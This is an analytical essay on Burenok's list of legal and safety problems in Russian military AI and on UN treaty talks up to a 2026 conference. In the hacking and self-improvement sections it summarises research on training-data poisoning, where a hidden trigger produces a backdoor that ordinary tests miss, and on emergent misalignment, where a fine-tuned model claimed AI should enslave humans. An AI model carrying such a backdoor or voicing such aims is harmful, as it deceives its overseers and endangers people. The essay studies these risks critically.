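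Puranen and Kukkola are also more sceptical than Burenok about AI's role in the war in Ukraine. They describe AI as so far "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" there, while he treats AI-based autonomy as a main feature of the newest weapons there. Part of the disagreement may be about definition. A drone that can follow a target after losing its radio link is a real military advance, but by the standard Burenok set in 2021 it may still be only very good automation.

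## Eight legal and safety problems he sees in military AI

In August 2021, six months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Burenok gave his fullest account of what could go wrong with military AI in a talk at Army-2021, the Defence Ministry's arms forum. He published it as an article in RARAN's Proceedings late that year. Burenok expects AI to make armies more effective but warns that it also creates many legal dangers. He argues for an international agreement and national rules that would require developers to build safeguards into military AI. He credits this idea to other specialists, whom he does not name.

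He starts from international humanitarian law, which he condenses into six prohibitions. Armed forces may not:

- attack civilians or civilian objects directly, especially those that people need to survive, such as water and heating pipes, power grids and hospitals
- use or threaten violence to terrorise civilians
- attack indiscriminately, hitting military and civilian objects alike
- cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage they expect
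- do extensive and lasting damage to the environment
- attack medical facilities or medical staff.

Burenok argues that robotic and autonomous systems do not yet operate within these limits, and he describes eight problems that developers and lawmakers would have to solve. He ends his discussion of most of them with a question he does not answer.

### The drone casualties

He cites American drone strikes as evidence that machines already break the rules. According to him, Pakistan's defence ministry said in 2013 that 317 strikes since 2008 had killed at least 67 civilians. He also cites the human rights group Reprieve, which supposedly found in 2014 that strikes in Pakistan and Yemen killed 28 civilians for every terrorist.

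The ministry also counted 2,160 dead militants, so by its account civilians were about 3 percent of the dead, while a ratio of 28 to 1 would make them about 97 percent. Much of the gap comes from a misreading of Reprieve, which had counted some 1,147 deaths in repeated attempts to kill 41 named men. That is 28 deaths per intended target, but some of the others who died may have been fighters too. The ministry's figure was also lower than the one the Pakistani government had given a UN investigator, which was at least 400 civilian deaths since 2004.

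Whichever figure is closer to the truth, people flew these drones, chose the targets and fired. The deaths are evidence of bad intelligence and bad human decisions, but weak evidence about AI. Russian diplomats treat human error as an argument for autonomous weapons. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, quotes a Russian paper of March 2019 in his slides, *Military Artificial Intelligence* (Kozyulin 2026). According to the paper, autonomous weapons could reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. Burenok's casualty figures support that argument at least as well as they support his own.

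### Lawful use and humane treatment

Burenok wants every military AI system to contain and follow all the limits of humanitarian law. A programmer can give a drone a map of hospitals and forbid it to fire at them, but proportionality is harder to program. It requires weighing expected civilian deaths against expected military advantage, and the law gives no common unit for comparing them. Kozyulin breaks the legal principles down into technical requirements, such as a library of images for telling soldiers from civilians. For proportionality, he lists enough computing power and an ability to assess military advantage, but he doesn't explain how to build that ability.

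Burenok treats humane behaviour as a separate problem. He asks how an AI system would spare medics, the wounded, the sick, shipwreck survivors and surrendering soldiers, and what signs it would use to tell fighters from non-fighters in the same place. Surrender is probably the hardest of these cases, because a soldier who gives up is still in uniform and may still be holding a rifle, so a machine has to interpret his intentions. Some soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones, but a person was watching the video and understood the gesture.

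Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which Russia is a party, already obliges states to examine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal. Burenok does not mention it, although the rules he wants on development and testing would fit naturally there. The review is less suited to AI as he defines it, because a system that rewrites its own software afterwards is no longer the weapon that the lawyers examined.

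### Who stands trial

Until now, Burenok writes, courts could find and punish the person who committed or ordered a war crime, as they did at Nuremberg. He asks whether the developer, the commander or somebody else should answer for a decision made by a machine, and calls this "the problem of the judge". He sees no obvious solution. Some specialists would hold the commander responsible, but he doubts that this is fair because a commander cannot control such a system, especially one with strong AI, Burenok's term for a system close to the human mind and able to improve itself.

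His objection is weaker than it looks. A court can judge a commander who sends out a weapon knowing that nobody can control it, because sending it out is a human decision. The case is harder when a commander had good reason to trust a well-tested system that then failed in a way nobody foresaw. There may then be no guilty person, although the state can still owe compensation.

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons partly addressed this problem in 2019, before Burenok wrote, when it adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, people must remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to machines. The principles are only recommendations, and they do not specify which person is responsible.

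Ekaterina Gnatik, a philosopher at RUDN University in Moscow, raises a difficulty missing from Burenok's list. In *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gnatik 2024), she quotes his definition of AI and argues that modern neural networks are "black boxes" whose makers often cannot explain a particular decision. This makes the problem of the judge worse, because a court may not be able to establish why the weapon fired. Gnatik thinks the main threat in military AI is the removal of people from decisions. She also cites Russian military authors who fear that opposing AI systems could react to each other in unforeseen ways and cause deterrence to fail, which Burenok also leaves out.

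### Developers who ignore the law

Burenok calls the next problem the "bad parent". He believes that the developed countries now building military AI are fairly respectful of humanitarian law, but that rogue states or terrorist groups might employ developers who disregard it. For this problem he does propose a remedy, an agreement between states to stop such work and prosecute the people who do it.

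Burenok gives Google as his example of good behaviour. He writes that after its staff protested, the company left two Pentagon projects, Maven and JEDI, and published a rule against developing technology for weapons or for harming people. He wrongly describes both projects as efforts to create autonomous combat systems. Maven used AI to analyse drone video, and JEDI was a cloud computing contract.

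Later events have also weakened the example. According to Kozyulin, Palantir took over the Maven work, and by 2026 the programme had a multi-year budget of 13 billion dollars. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge not to build AI for weapons from its published principles. Its executives argued that companies and governments in democracies should work together on AI that supports national security. A company's managers can drop a voluntary rule whenever they choose, so the episode supports the case for the binding rules that Burenok favours.

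His division between respectful states and rogue ones has also held up poorly. He gives power grids as an obvious example of what armies must not attack. In June 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, who had been Russia's defence minister until May, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. Russia rejects the court's jurisdiction. The case doesn't involve AI, but it suggests that which state uses a weapon can matter more than whether its developers come from a developed country.

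### Hacking, damage and self-improvement

Three of the technical problems Burenok sees are tampering, failure in unfamiliar conditions, and loss of control over a system that changes. AI safety researchers also study these problems, usually under other names.

Burenok wants guaranteed protection against hackers who plant malicious programs in a military AI system. He writes that some specialists believe AI, particularly strong AI, could repel such attacks by itself. He finds no convincing evidence for this, since strong AI does not exist. His caution was sensible, but the danger begins earlier than he suggests, because an enemy could corrupt a system's training data before the system reaches the army. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a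 language model produce gibberish whenever a hidden trigger appeared in a prompt. Ordinary tests that never use the trigger would not reveal the problem. The number of documents needed hardly changed with the size of the model, though the largest model they tested was small by the standards of 2026.

On the problem of "mental stability", Burenok reasons that strong AI will be close to the human mind and so might go mad as people do, if exposed to jamming, electromagnetic radiation, explosions, bullets or shrapnel. There is little reason to expect damaged electronics to produce anything like human madness. But the practical worry about damage and interference is sound even without strong AI, because any drone with a damaged camera or a false satellite signal may attack the wrong thing.

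One answer is to make a weapon stop attacking when its sensors disagree or its link fails. Kozyulin wants operators to be able to halt a mission in an emergency, but jamming can block their order. Jamming is also a main reason for giving drones autonomy, and the Bolt drone that Burenok described in 2025 is meant to finish its task after losing contact. If an army's drones stopped attacking whenever they lost their link, an enemy could easily disarm them by jamming it.

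Burenok calls the danger of self-improvement "bad upbringing". He asks what software or hardware could keep a system's changes to itself within acceptable bounds. He had already raised the matter at the end of his April 2021 article in Military Thought, where he discussed the responsibility of AI's creators. He wrote, in Fink's translation, that designers who let even the most perfect system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms are taking all of humanity with them down "a very risky path".

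Burenok distinguishes AI from automation partly by its ability to improve its own software. His warning about self-improvement therefore applies to every system he would count as real AI, and limiting self-improvement would also limit an ability he wants these systems to have. Engineers can avoid the problem by freezing the software once it has been tested and testing it again after each update, but the system will then adapt more slowly to the enemy.

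A 2025 experiment supports his concern. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. Some of these answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers chose the training data, so this was not self-improvement, and nobody has shown that a weapon would change in the same way. But the result makes it risky to assume that a system that learns a new skill in the field will otherwise stay the same.

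### Why fear something not worth building?

Burenok brings up strong AI when he discusses the judge, hacking, mental stability, self-improvement and human motivation. In April 2021 he had dismissed wide-ranging military AI as not worth building. If he was right, armies would have little reason to build the system that worried him most a few months later.

The two views are compatible if someone other than an army builds strong AI, such as a company that wants to sell it to everyone, or if a state builds it despite the cost. Burenok makes neither argument. The first has become more plausible now that companies sell general-purpose models. If it is right, rules that cover only military developers would come too late.

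Some of his colleagues would dismiss the worry. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal Burenok edits, Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024) argue that AI derives from human intelligence and so cannot exceed it. They add that the main difference between a machine and a person is that the machine has no soul. Their first argument fails, since chess programs easily beat the people who wrote them. They are more useful on trust, where they suggest testing AI systems for transport, medicine and war with methods that educators use to measure knowledge. Such tests might measure a system's knowledge of the rules, but not whether it would follow them in combat.

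### Soldiers who stop learning

The last problem Burenok raises is soldiers' motivation to learn. He asks why a soldier would work to improve his knowledge and skills if AI solves most tasks, and he offers no remedy.

There is some evidence of a related effect in medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22 percent of patients, compared with 28 percent before they started using AI. The study was not randomized, so other changes may explain part of the fall, and it measured performance, not motivation. The risk is greater for an army, because an enemy will try to disable its AI when it is needed most. Regular training without AI would be an obvious precaution. Burenok's 2026 argument that success depends on inventive human planners is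 another reason for such training.

He then extends the problem to all of humanity. Strong AI could make unlimited quantities of goods and works of art, all better than people's own, and solve problems at work and at home. Burenok thinks that people would then lose the incentive to develop further, and he leaves open whether they could find a new meaning for their existence. He argues for this large conclusion in only a few sentences. People still study and play chess decades after machines overtook them, which suggests that they can care about something without being the best at it. But they may be less willing to spend years learning a profession that no longer pays.

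### The American principles

Burenok considers one existing attempt to reduce these risks, the ethical principles the US Defense Department adopted in February 2020. He lists four: responsibility, impartiality, openness to analysis, and governability, which includes the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. He dismisses them as a declaration of good intentions with no mechanism for carrying them out.

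The official list has five principles, but Burenok, who relied on a Russian news report, leaves out reliability. This principle requires each AI system to have well-defined uses and to be tested for safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life. The omission matters because testing is the closest thing on the list to a mechanism for putting the principles into practice.

He is right that the list alone requires very little. But he does not mention Directive 3000.09, an internal rule that had bound the department since 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it makes senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. A revision in January 2023 tied the directive to the ethical principles. However, "appropriate" is vague, and the department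 can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. In 2023 the United States also launched a political declaration on military AI, which calls for human oversight and testing but does not bind the states that join it.

Burenok names no better Russian rule, so readers cannot tell whether the fault he finds is specific to the United States or common to every country building such weapons, including Russia.

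### His treaty and Russia's position

Burenok asks for agreements regulating how all states develop, test and adopt military AI, and for others targeting developers who deliberately ignore the law. He does not call for a ban on autonomous weapons or say that a person must approve every attack.

The agreement against rogue developers fits Russian policy because it would restrict others, but Russia has opposed general rules for all states. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, reports that Russia opposed a ban or any other new regulation at the UN, while saying that it did not doubt the need for human control. In September 2021, shortly after Burenok's talk, its delegation gave a presentation on the advantages of AI and machine vision. Russian diplomats also said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, while Shoigu announced that Russia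 had begun to produce robots able to fight on their own.

Others in Moscow shared Burenok's wish for some limits. Nadibaidze notes that Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of the Security Council, called for regulation of military AI in 2019, and that former president Dmitry Medvedev urged restrictions on some uses of AI in 2021. Neither call changed Russia's diplomatic position. In November 2023 Russia was one of five states to vote against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which 164 supported. In a statement quoted by Kozyulin, the Foreign Ministry said that existing law fully covers such weapons and needs no adaptation. It saw no grounds for a treaty or a moratorium. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute, calls this a "minimalist" vision of human oversight. In April 2026 Russia acknowledged in a statement to the UN Disarmament Commission that new technology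 could create additional risks as well as improve compliance with the law.

The dispute peaked in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. About 100 states supported binding rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft still proposed at about two in the morning to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to these words, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

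Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 without promising that it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a "significant achievement".

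Russian scholars disagree about whether a treaty could work. Begishev (2026) goes much further than Burenok, proposing in *United Nations Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Use* a binding ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Kozyulin considers a ban impossible, partly because states do not trust one another and could not verify compliance.

Kozyulin's objection also applies to Burenok's proposed agreements, which include no inspections. Inspectors can count missiles, but a developer can remove a limit from a weapon's software and restore it before they arrive. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it.
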